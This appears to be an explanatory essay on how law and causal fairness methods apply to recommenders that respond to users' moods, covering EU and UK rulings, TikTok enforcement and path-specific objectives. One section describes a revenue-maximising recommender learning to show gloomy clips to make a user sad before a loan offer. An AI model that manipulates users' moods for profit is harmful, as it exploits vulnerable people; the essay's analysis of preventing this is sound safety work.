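Lawmakers have written very few rules about mood itself. They have regulated unfair selling, manipulative software, sensitive data and the design of large platforms, and a company that responds to a low mood may break several of these rules or none. The European Union's rules are the most detailed. As of December 2026, they leave the example app largely free to play calmer music on a bad evening. Offering the $500 loan at half past eleven is legally riskier, and much depends on what the company knew.

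### Selling to someone in a low mood

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) prohibits selling methods that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort consumers' decisions. Authorities usually judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful. Article 5(3) sets a more protective test for people who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". These categories don't obviously include someone who has had a bad day.

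In guidance it adopted on 17 December 2021, the European Commission interpreted vulnerability under the directive more broadly, to include people who are temporarily vulnerable because of their situation. In one example, a trader detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their personal life and uses this to time emotion-based advertisements. In another, a lender targets someone whom a different lender has cut off for not paying. The Commission thinks such targeting could amount to "undue influence", which would make it an illegal, aggressive practice. It also counts continuing to scroll through a feed as a consumer decision, so the directive may apply to a video app that keeps a tired man watching, even if he spends nothing.

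The guidance doesn't bind courts. In both of the Commission's examples, the trader knows about the person's trouble. The directive likewise treats exploiting a grave misfortune as a sign of aggressive selling only if the trader is aware of the misfortune. But the company in the loan example may know only that people who browse in a certain way accept more loans. It is unclear whether a company is "aware" of a pattern that its model has learned but no employee has looked at.

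The Italian competition authority fined Compass Banca €4.7 million. The lender sold insurance alongside its loans, and the authority stressed that people asking for loans typically need money quickly. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held in the same dispute that even an average consumer's decisions can suffer from cognitive biases, but it didn't treat selling the two products together as aggressive in every case. In *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021) found significant barriers to using EU consumer law against this kind of exploitation. One obvious barrier is proof, since customers can't see why they got an offer.

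British law covers temporary states more directly. Business Companion's *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), a guide for traders, lists "the circumstances they are in" among the reasons a consumer may be vulnerable, alongside age, health and credulity. In separate advice, Business Companion says people move in and out of vulnerability, for example after a bereavement.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

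The EU may soon replace its 2005 directive. The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 and announced it in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to give their views, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The act would not apply until a year after it enters into force, so the 2005 directive still governs the loan.

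Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban advertisements that rely on profiling when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when the trader uses sensitive data such as health data, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include one. The Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes broader safeguards against personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. The blog's account is more reliable on this point because it follows the proposal's wording article by article.

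The proposal would also rewrite the vulnerability test to cover any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A man whose wife has just died could qualify, but a man who has quarrelled at work probably couldn't, even if both would accept the same loan that night.

Article 13 comes closest to covering the candle that costs a sad customer $18 and everyone else $12. It would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. An overcharge of $6 may not count as harm, and a company whose model raises prices for certain browsing patterns may not be reasonably certain that a customer is vulnerable. The company would not have to process more personal data to find out. A company that never investigates its own prices could therefore be legally safer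 than one that does.

The Commission proposes letting users switch off features that keep them scrolling. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objects that an "off" switch in the settings leaves the responsibility with the user, whose choice these apps aim to undermine. Her objection applies especially late at night, when the person who needs the switch may be too tired to look for it. Her political group wants addictive features to stay off until users agree to them, and recommendations to be unpersonalised by default.

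### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, breaking these bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

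Mood isn't one of the causes listed in (b). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret vulnerability broadly, including emotional susceptibility, but it must still result from one of those causes. Long-lasting depression might count as a disability, but a single low evening wouldn't. An offer aimed at people in severe debt could fall under the ban because of their economic situation, whatever their mood.

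Point (a) doesn't require a vulnerable group, so it could apply to mood. The Commission's examples include background sounds or images that make users anxious and so lead them into seriously harmful behaviour. The example app's method is simpler, as it only offers a loan at a good moment. One loan at a normal interest rate may not cause significant harm, though harm can build up over repeated offers.

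The guidelines also exempt "lawful persuasion". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that a distortion of behaviour must go beyond lawful persuasion to be illegal. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the system should operate openly and respect people's autonomy. A playlist labelled "calmer songs for tonight", with a button to turn it off, fits this description. The loan fits it less well because the man doesn't know why it has appeared. These guidelines aren't binding either, as the Commission acknowledges, and the Court of Justice has the final word.

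Separate rules cover emotion recognition, but only by systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) stresses this limit, which excludes inferences from clicks, searches and late-night use. The Commission counts analysing how someone types as emotion recognition, but not analysing the words he types. The music recommender that tracked how long its user held each key would probably be covered. The example app would not, even though it might learn just as much from its user's browsing.

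The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Elsewhere, it classes emotion recognition as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The bans remain in force, and since August 2026 the Act has also required that people be told when an emotion recognition system is analysing them.

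### When an inferred mood is health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to several kinds of sensitive data, including data about mental health. A company usually needs a person's explicit consent to use such data. Using ordinary personal data also requires a legal basis, but the company has more to choose from.

A company can't avoid the stricter rules by inferring the sensitive fact instead of asking for it. In 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations online, including their partners' names. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the court held that this indirect disclosure was enough for the stricter rules to apply. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacy, Lindenapotheke, it decided that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even if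 the medicine needed no prescription and the customer was only probably buying it for themselves.

Neither case was about mood, but they suggest how a court might reason. The label "probably depressed" is information about health, even if the software is often wrong, while "wants calm music" is not. "Low tonight" falls between them. Healthy people have bad evenings, but a file that records "low" every night for three weeks comes close to describing a disorder. Software that starts with ordinary data could therefore end up with health data just by keeping its records.

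The classification also matters for advertising. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data. This ban covers a mood score only if the score counts as health data. In that case, a platform can't use it to target advertisements for the loan, even with the user's consent. The DSA also bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

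These bans don't cover a streaming service that only offers licensed songs, because it isn't an online platform under the DSA. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the bans to other traders.

### TikTok and the design of feeds

The DSA places further duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, and they must assess and reduce serious risks to users' mental well-being. The two official actions most relevant to mood were both brought against TikTok under the second duty.

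In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay and other features of TikTok's design broke the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission was concerned a constant supply of new videos could put people on "autopilot". According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, the Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks, including at night, and changing the recommender. It considered TikTok's existing screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. A Commission spokesman said TikTok was the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU (TRT World, *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

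The second preliminary finding, on 6 November 2026, concerned the recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), the European Commission argues that the feed shows users more of what they interact with, which can harm them, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when the repeated content is about sadness, isolation or body image. This is essentially the loop between browsing and mood, although the Commission's case is about whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risk.

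Regulating design avoids a problem that consumer law has with the loan, because the Commission doesn't have to show that TikTok knew a particular viewer was sad. It only has to show that the company handled a foreseeable risk badly. The findings are still preliminary, and TikTok can respond to them. If the Commission confirms them, TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

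### Consent from a problem gambler

Companies often rely on their users' consent, which people may give when they aren't thinking clearly. The English courts examined this problem in detail in *RTM v Bonne Terre*. The claimant, whom the courts called RTM, described himself as a recovering online gambling addict. He sued Sky Betting and Gaming over the cookies, profiling and marketing it used on him between 2017 and 2019, and argued that they had made him gamble and lose more.

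In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in RTM's favour in the High Court. He had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but she did not consider these sufficient. In her view, valid consent depended on the person's actual state of mind or, failing that, on a fully autonomous choice, together with some minimum standard of evidence. RTM met none of these criteria. She found that his gambling condition had impaired his autonomy, so his consent was "insufficiently freely given".

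The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 21 April 2026. According to the official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), a company must prove that the person made a statement or took some other clear action that signified agreement, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The court judges both objectively, so RTM's state of mind was irrelevant, and so was whether a vulnerability had impaired his ability to decide.

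The company and the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, had both argued that it mattered whether a company knew or should have known that its customer was a problem gambler. The court rejected this too, so it gave the company's knowledge less weight in deciding consent than the company had proposed.

The court relied partly on the need for legal and practical certainty, which is a strong consideration. A website can record that someone ticked a box but not how he felt, so under the High Court's test a company could have followed every visible rule and still lacked consent. The drawback is that consent offers little protection when people need it most. If a gambling addiction doesn't invalidate a ticked box, a passing low mood is very unlikely to. The man in the example app could agree to marketing at one in the morning, regret it a few hours later and still have given valid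 consent, though he could withdraw it.

RTM's loss isn't final. SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) reports that the case will go back to the High Court. The Court of Appeal found that the judge had been wrong to treat profiling for direct marketing as necessarily unlawful, but it didn't declare all of the company's marketing lawful. In *Consent is objective, not subjective* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin thinks the court's side remarks may allow a different argument. One such argument could rest on the GDPR's separate requirement that companies process data fairly, which applies even when consent is valid. Courts in the EU don't have to follow the judgment, although it interprets legislation that came from the EU.

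Another gambler, Mr Gibson, sued Betfair on different grounds, including negligence and breach of statutory duty. He claimed that the company knew, or should have known, that he had a gambling problem. 3VB's *Court of Appeal Judgment in "Landmark" Gambling Dispute* reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2025.

### American law and a company's own rule

In the United States, the main federal law is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The loan company would argue that the man could have closed the offer, as he did at lunchtime. The Commission could answer that he couldn't have known the company had timed it for an evening when he was less likely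 to close it.

Federal action on mental health has so far dealt more with broken promises about data than with the timing of recommendations. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million because it had shared users' data with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising after promising to keep it private.

Some states have more specific rules. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects information about mental health even when an algorithm has inferred it from data unrelated to health. A company needs consent to collect this information unless it is necessary for something the consumer has requested. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. The sad customer would learn that an algorithm had used his data to set the $18 price, but not that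 his sadness had raised it.

Companies also set their own limits. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said none would appear near conversations about sensitive subjects, including mental health. This rule protects people at an obviously bad moment, and unlike the laws on unfair selling, it doesn't require anyone to prove harm. But OpenAI can change the rule whenever it likes, and the rule depends on the subject of the conversation rather than the user's mood. Someone who has been crying and asks about cheap flights could still see an advertisement.

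### The cost of finding out

To find out whether its recommender exploits low moods, a company needs some evidence of which users were low, but the law discourages collecting it in several ways. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. If the moods count as health data, the company will usually need explicit consent as well. The results could also hurt the company, because it could no longer say that it was unaware of the effect.

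The AI Act addresses a similar problem with discrimination by letting developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. But most music and shopping apps aren't high-risk systems, and selling loans to people when they are most distressed isn't discrimination in the usual sense.

A company could instead ask a few hundred volunteers to report their moods for a month, with their explicit consent and a promise to keep the answers from its advertising teams. This would expose far fewer people than inferring everyone's mood, and it would give the company better data than guesses from browsing. However, people in the worst moods may be the least likely to fill in the questionnaire.

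## Choosing which signals may carry mood's influence

Mood can influence a recommendation through many signals, from a typed request to the hour at which someone opens the app. Designers have to decide which of these signals are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues wrote definitions for making such decisions about attributes like sex, race and religion. They didn't discuss mood, so applying their definitions to it is an extension, and some of the decisions change because mood differs from those attributes.

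### Forbidding by default or allowing by default

*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives Berkeley's 1973 admission rates as 44% for men and 34% for women, a gap that choice of department explained. To call the gap fair, the university has to accept gender's influence on admission through that choice. Someone who thought schools had steered girls away from the less competitive departments might not accept it. Both sides could draw the same causal graph and disagree only about whether department is a resolving variable.

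Once people have agreed on the labels, they can apply the definition mechanically. A prediction exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if a directed path from the protected attribute to the prediction is not blocked by a resolving variable. If department is resolving, the path gender → department → admission is acceptable, but a direct arrow from gender to admission is not. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint because it treats every path as a problem until someone justifies it.

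The benevolent viewpoint allows every path except those that run through a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the attribute that should not affect the decision. An applicant's name, for example, can be a proxy for gender. A path through a proxy counts only as "potential" proxy discrimination, because the proxy may influence the prediction in two ways that cancel out. The test for actual *proxy discrimination* is an intervention. A predictor R is free of it if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

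P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

In other words, the distribution of decisions must stay the same if we swap the name on every application and let everything that depends on the name change with it.

In the example app, mood takes the place of gender. Suppose the designers label the stated want, W, as resolving. W blocks M→W→R and M→W→X→R, so only M→X→R carries unresolved influence. If they take the benevolent viewpoint instead and label the behavioural signals, X, as a proxy, they object to both paths through X, including the one that starts with a request. With the made-up coefficients from the earlier example, a low mood raises each score by 0.82, which divides as follows:

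| Viewpoint | Album: allowed | Album: objectionable | Course: allowed | Course: objectionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, W resolving | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Benevolent, X a proxy | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The benevolent viewpoint is stricter here only because X combines all the behavioural signals. If the designers labelled repeated opening of the app as a proxy but not dwell time, this viewpoint would rule out less. The intervention test also discards more useful information than the table suggests. It requires that the score not respond to X at all, whatever made X change, so the music slot could no longer use the record of which albums the man never finishes.

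The choice of viewpoint matters most for signals that nobody has examined. Suppose an engineer proposes adding typing speed to the model. A sceptic would leave it out until someone showed that its influence was acceptable, while a benevolent designer would include it until someone noticed that it revealed mood. With hundreds of signals, the benevolent designer will miss some bad ones, and the sceptic will exclude many harmless ones. A sceptic who accepts no resolving variables ends up with full invariance, the requirement that changing a user's mood, by any path, leaves the recommendation unchanged. The app then couldn't play calm music for a user whose mood led him to ask for it.

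Kilbertus and colleagues also outline how to train simple linear predictors that meet each definition. They acknowledge that judging every path separately would be more thorough, but call this "tedious in practice".

### How mood differs from sex and race

A complaint about mood-based treatment compares how one person is treated at different times, whereas a sex discrimination complaint usually compares a woman with a similar man. Because everyone feels low sometimes, a recommender that treats people badly when they feel low doesn't single out a fixed group. But people with depression feel low much more often, so for them the bad treatment could be almost permanent.

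Psychologists can randomly assign moods with a film clip, as in the water-bottle experiment, and test what a mood causes. Nobody can randomly assign sex or race, which is partly why Kilbertus and colleagues introduced proxies. But a live app records only traces of mood, and its designers still have to judge each trace individually.

The largest difference between mood and sex is that people often want recommendations to respond to their mood. Few applicants would ask a university to consider their sex, whereas Deezer's listeners complained that their playlists ignored the occasion. Applying the sceptic's viewpoint to mood therefore denies people more of what they want than applying it to sex, at least for song recommendations.

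A platform can change a user's mood, unlike their race, and this creates a problem that the definitions of Kilbertus and colleagues don't cover.

### When the recommendation changes the mood

Mood is both a cause and an effect of recommendations. To draw this as a causal graph, we can unroll the loop over time by giving each moment its own nodes:

M₁ → R₁ → M₂ → R₂

The man's mood at nine o'clock (M₁) affects what the app shows him (R₁), which affects his mood at ten (M₂), which affects what it shows him next. The designers can use resolving variables and proxies to decide which influence of M₁ on R₁ to allow, but not to decide whether the app should try to influence M₂.

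An app might have a financial reason to do so. Suppose that at nine it can show the man a calm album, which earns 3 cents, or a stream of gloomy clips, which earns 2. The album leaves him in an ordinary mood, and the clips leave him in a low one. Later in the evening, the offer slot earns an average of 1 cent from him if his mood is ordinary and 4 cents if it is low. The album therefore brings in an average of 3 + 1 = 4 cents, and the clips 2 + 4 = 6. A system that maximises the evening's revenue will learn to show the clips, even if nobody at the company wants to make people sad.

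*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers one solution. It considers "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to specify what we want and deliberate interference can easily do harm. Its examples include political beliefs and a user's preferences. Mood fits this description fairly well. Most people would rather not be sad, but they also use sad music to feel understood, and a company would struggle to specify the right mood for every user at every hour.

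Farquhar and colleagues remove the system's incentive to influence the delicate state, rather than rewarding it for producing the right state. A system has such an incentive when a directed path runs from its action, through the delicate state, to its reward. They train it on a *path-specific objective*, which counts an action's effect on the reward only along paths that avoid the delicate state. In the example, the designers calculate later revenue using the mood the man would have had without the app's influence. If that mood is ordinary, the album scores 3 + 1 = 4 and the clips 2 + 1 = 3, so the system picks the album.

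The designers need an estimate of how his mood would have developed. They could simulate his mood under a trusted recommender, assume a rule for how moods change on their own, or freeze the mood at its current value. Freezing is the simplest option but unrealistic, because a low mood usually fades. Beyond a single step, experiments can't in general identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions, so any estimate depends partly on the designers' model of how moods change.

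Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot-like agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10. A person is standing in the short way, and the agent could push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him, while an agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long way. But if the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the second agent takes the short way.

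The path-specific objective lets the app respond to a mood it didn't cause, which is helpful in one of its slots and harmful in the other. A man who comes home low after a quarrel can still get calmer music, but the app can also still offer him the loan at half past eleven. The objective stops a system from making people sad for profit, but not from profiting when they are already sad. To prevent that, the designers still need resolving variables or proxies.

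The objective also doesn't reward the system for improving users' moods. Someone who asks for music to lift his mood can still get it, but if a song keeps him listening because it made him feel better, the system doesn't learn from that. This is a real drawback for a service whose users want it to change how they feel.

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the state is also "stable", meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, since a company may fairly try to earn loyalty. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender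 that chose at random caused some drift. Mood is probably unstable in a similar way. In Kelly and Sharot's experiments, negative web pages lowered people's moods and led them to choose more negative pages without any system steering them.

### A mood chosen on a wheel

Of all the signals an app might use, a mood that the user picks is the strongest candidate for a resolving variable, because the user knows he has picked it, sees the label and can change it. Deezer's Flow Moods, for example, lets users pick a mood, though the system also uses behavioural signals.

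In Bontempelli and colleagues' system, a neural network turns each song's audio into a list of 256 numbers. Six classifiers, one for each setting, use those numbers to compute scores between 0 and 1. If the threshold were 0.7, for example, a song that scored 0.9 for Chill and 0.2 for Party would be eligible under Chill but not Party.

Among the eligible songs, Deezer still favours those that suit the user's taste, which it estimates from listening records that carry traces of past moods. A month of bad evenings could change which Chill songs the user hears, and this influence doesn't pass through tonight's choice. The filter leaves this unresolved influence in place but limits it by excluding songs below the Chill threshold.

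Deezer's 2021 feature announcement, *Get in Touch with your Feelings with Flow Moods*, recommends the Melancholy setting to anyone who wants "a good cry" or to "wallow in sorrow", so a listener who selects it should expect sad music. Listeners who don't want to choose a mood can press the centre of the mood wheel to start the ordinary playlist.

Bontempelli and colleagues report that the share of users listening through Flow rose after the launch, but they withhold the figures for confidentiality. Even with the figures, a rise in use wouldn't show that listeners in a low mood were better off. They do publish the pattern of use for two weeks in April 2022, when Motivation was consistently the most popular setting, Party rose on Fridays and at weekends, and Focus was more popular on weekdays. This pattern seems to reflect workouts, parties and office hours more than how people felt, which supports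 treating the setting as a stated want. It also means the company learns less about people's moods than the feature's name suggests.

*Moodplay* (Andjelkovic, Parra and O'Donovan, 2018) offered finer control by placing musicians on a map of 266 moods and giving users a slider for how much mood should count. In a study of 279 people, the map helped users understand their recommendations, but a version that also used the trail of a person's movements across the map was too confusing. Someone tired at midnight may prefer a simpler control, such as six buttons.

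### Requests in the user's own words

Since late 2025, several large platforms have let people type what they want. Spotify's *You’re in Control* announced Prompted Playlist, which began as a test in New Zealand in December 2025. Users describe the music they want and set rules for it, and the system combines these instructions with their entire listening history. When Spotify extended the test in January 2026, its example rules included adding only new artists and leaving out certain genres.

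A typed request can include details that a wheel can't, such as "calm, but nothing about breakups". It can also last longer than the mood behind it. Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify* explains that users can have these playlists refresh daily or weekly. Someone who asks for songs about loneliness on a bad day could still be getting new ones the following month. Although they asked for the songs, it would be safer for the app to check with them after a few days than to assume from the original request that they still want them.

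Users of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, can change their feeds for three days by writing a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and saying what they want to see more or less of, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Many moods last about that long. But the post has to be public, which is awkward for someone who wants fewer posts about the illness his mother has just died of. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* adds that Meta hasn't disclosed how it weighs requests against other signals, so outsiders can't tell how much a request changes a user's feed.

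A request can also affect the feed beyond its three-day limit. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says that engaging with many of the requested posts "should teach the main algo" to show such content on an ongoing basis. This is the path M→W→X→R from the example app. A low mood prompts a request, the request brings up certain posts, and the reader's attention to those posts changes his feed after the request has expired. The sceptic's definition allows this path because it passes through a stated want. That seems too permissive over several weeks, since the reader asked for a temporary change. Designers could prevent this by leaving behaviour during a temporary request out of the lasting profile.

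### Settings, searches and skips

Unlike most signals, a setting that the man chose last Sunday, when he was calm, can't have been influenced by tonight's mood, so it needs no justification as a resolving variable. A rule such as "no loan offers after ten" keeps his mood from affecting whether he sees loan offers late at night. He could also set a rule that responds to his mood through a later choice, such as "when I pick Melancholy, stop after an hour".

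There is some evidence that people benefit when recommendations follow what they would like to want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on people's actual preferences with ones based on their ideal preferences. People were more likely to choose what they actually wanted and enjoyed it more, but with the ideal recommendations they felt better off, considered their time better spent and were more willing to pay for the service. Ideal preferences differ from the preferences people have when calm, though. A person can still have high ideals on a miserable evening, and when calm he can forget how much he needs an easy comedy after a hard day.

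Social feeds look very different when they are ranked by users' stated values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose which values they wanted to see in their X feeds, then reordered the posts to match. Across 188 feeds, the new order had an average rank correlation of only 0.06 with the original, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If we ignore ties, the two feeds put a pair of posts in the same order only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The designers' choice of signal can therefore greatly change the order of a feed, though the comparison doesn't show which feed was better for people.

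A search is also a deliberate request, but a narrow one. Someone who searches for "why do I feel so bad" has revealed a lot about their mood but hasn't asked for anything that could justify showing them an offer. Designers can use a search to choose its results without using it for any other recommendation.

Skips are harder to interpret. A listener may skip a song because he dislikes it or because it is wrong for tonight, and Deezer's users found skips a clumsy way to tell the app which. An app could reasonably treat a skip as "not now" and rank similar songs lower for the rest of the session, which lets mood influence the music in a way most listeners would welcome. But a listener who is too tired to reach for his phone won't skip anything, so the app shouldn't treat a lack of skips as approval.

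Refusals should count for more when the app is selling something. The man who dismissed the loan at lunchtime refused it clearly, and if the app still withholds it that night, at worst he has to look for the loan himself. Social platforms have similar controls. Infobae, a news site, reports that TikTok says its "Not interested" option reduces similar recommendations. It contrasts this with an irritated comment, which may count as engagement.

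### Dwell time, replies and late-night use

Dwell time and late-night use require no deliberate statement from the user. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how far such signals depart from what people say they care about. The researchers asked 715 American users of X to rate the importance of 19 values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks. A language model then rated the values that each post expressed.

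The researchers compared how each person ranked their values with how often those values appeared in posts. The average correlation for posts from followed accounts was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. But the correlation for the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts was −0.15, so on average it slightly favoured values that people said mattered less to them. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

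Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlations for replies were close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 1% chance of a reply adds more to a post's score than a 20% chance of a like.

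This explanation is plausible but unproven, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. The personal engagement data contained only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If the 6.8% applies to these, about 65 were replies. The feeds date from autumn 2024, and X has since changed its ranking. Other research supports the general pattern, though. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that users were less likely to prefer the political posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected, even though this ranking kept people on the platform longer in the company's own tests.

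Neither study measured mood, and values change far more slowly than mood does. Their findings are still relevant because signals from the same person can point in opposite directions, and the quick reaction may be the worse guide. The X study's team has built a browser extension that reorders feeds by people's stated values. But in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Epstein said it could lead to feeds that merely echo a person's tastes.

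Dwell time is even more ambiguous than a reply, because people may linger out of interest, alarm or exhaustion. In music, long listening usually means that the song suits the person, so an app can use dwell time to choose among songs that already fit the listener's request. That restriction limits the harm, as Deezer's filter does. The case for using dwell time is weaker in a social feed, because lingering on distressing posts can bring up more of them.

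There is almost no reason to treat late-night use as a resolving variable. It measures mood poorly, since people also stay up because of night shifts, new babies and jet lag, and they don't open an app at midnight to request different treatment. Music recommendations would lose little without it, because average listening barely differed by hour in the Spotify data. It is more useful to the seller in the offer slot, which is a good reason to label it a proxy.

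### A click mixes want and weakness

Most recommenders learn to predict clicks and purchases, and mood can raise both by making a person easier to persuade. A rule that lets mood affect a recommendation only by changing what the user will choose would therefore still allow the recommender to exploit that vulnerability. Kilbertus and colleagues describe the equivalent rule for discrimination, in which the true outcome is the only resolving variable. It can make sense there when the outcome is a fact such as whether someone repaid a loan.

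Suppose 4% of users click on the stress-relief course on ordinary evenings and 10% on evenings when their mood is low. Of the 6 extra percentage points, 5 might come from people who want help with stress and 1 from people who give in to the midnight deadline, or the reverse. The click records would be identical in both cases. If the designers label the click as resolving, they accept the deadline's effect along with the wish for help, and if they label it a proxy, they reject both.

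To distinguish a mood-dependent preference from emotional vulnerability, designers need signals that the two affect differently. Someone who searches for a stress course before seeing any offer probably wants one, as does someone who still chooses it when the offer has no deadline. If they cancel the next morning, vulnerability becomes more likely, though a bad first lesson would also explain the cancellation. None of these signals is conclusive, but each gives designers more evidence than the click alone.

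Even a stated want can contain the same mixture. A man who types "quick loan" after an argument may have needed the money all week, or he may want anything that feels like a solution. The label "resolving" fits W only where people would later stand by most of the requests they make in a low mood, which is far more likely for songs than for loans.

### One signal, different decisions

Whether a variable is resolving therefore depends on the decision as well as the variable. Choice of department may justify a gap between men's and women's admission rates at Berkeley, but it wouldn't justify charging women more for parking. Similarly, a user's choice of Melancholy justifies playing sad songs but not showing a gambling bonus. The user asked only for the music, even though both recommendations would respond to the same mood through the same button.

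The designers therefore need a separate set of labels for each slot. The following choices are reasonable for an app that plays music and also carries gambling offers:

| Signal | May it affect the next song? | May it affect a gambling offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen mood | Yes | No |
| Typed request | Yes, until the request expires | Only to show the page he asked for, with no added bonus |
| Setting made in a calm state | Yes | Yes, especially to block offers |
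| Search | Yes, in the search results | Only in the search results |
| Skip or dismissal | Yes, for the current session | Yes, as a lasting refusal |
| Dwell time | Yes, among songs that fit his request | No |
| Late-night use | No | No |

The music column is close to the benevolent viewpoint, and the gambling column is close to the sceptic's. A wrong song wastes only a few minutes of the listener's time, so designers can allow most signals and remove the ones that cause trouble. For gambling, they should have to justify each signal before it has any effect, because a wrong offer can cost the user a month's rent.

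These labels work only if the company keeps each slot's data separate. Many signals end up in a single profile of the user, and if the offer slot uses that profile, the Melancholy button can affect its offers even though the button isn't among its inputs. The label on the music slot would still be correct, but the man's request for sad songs would have helped determine when he was offered a bet.

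## What users lose if recommendations ignore mood

Labelling every signal for every slot takes work, and reasonable people will disagree about some of the labels. A designer could avoid labelling by requiring full invariance, so that changing a user's mood never changes what they see. The loss to users would depend on what the app recommends.

### What full invariance requires

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision about someone fair if it would have been the same had he belonged to a different demographic group. With mood in place of the group, the condition is

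P(R(m) = r | tonight's evidence) = P(R(m′) = r | tonight's evidence)

Here m is the man's actual mood, m′ is any other mood, and R(m′) is the score an item would have received if his mood had been m′. The evidence is everything the app has observed about him tonight, including his actual mood.

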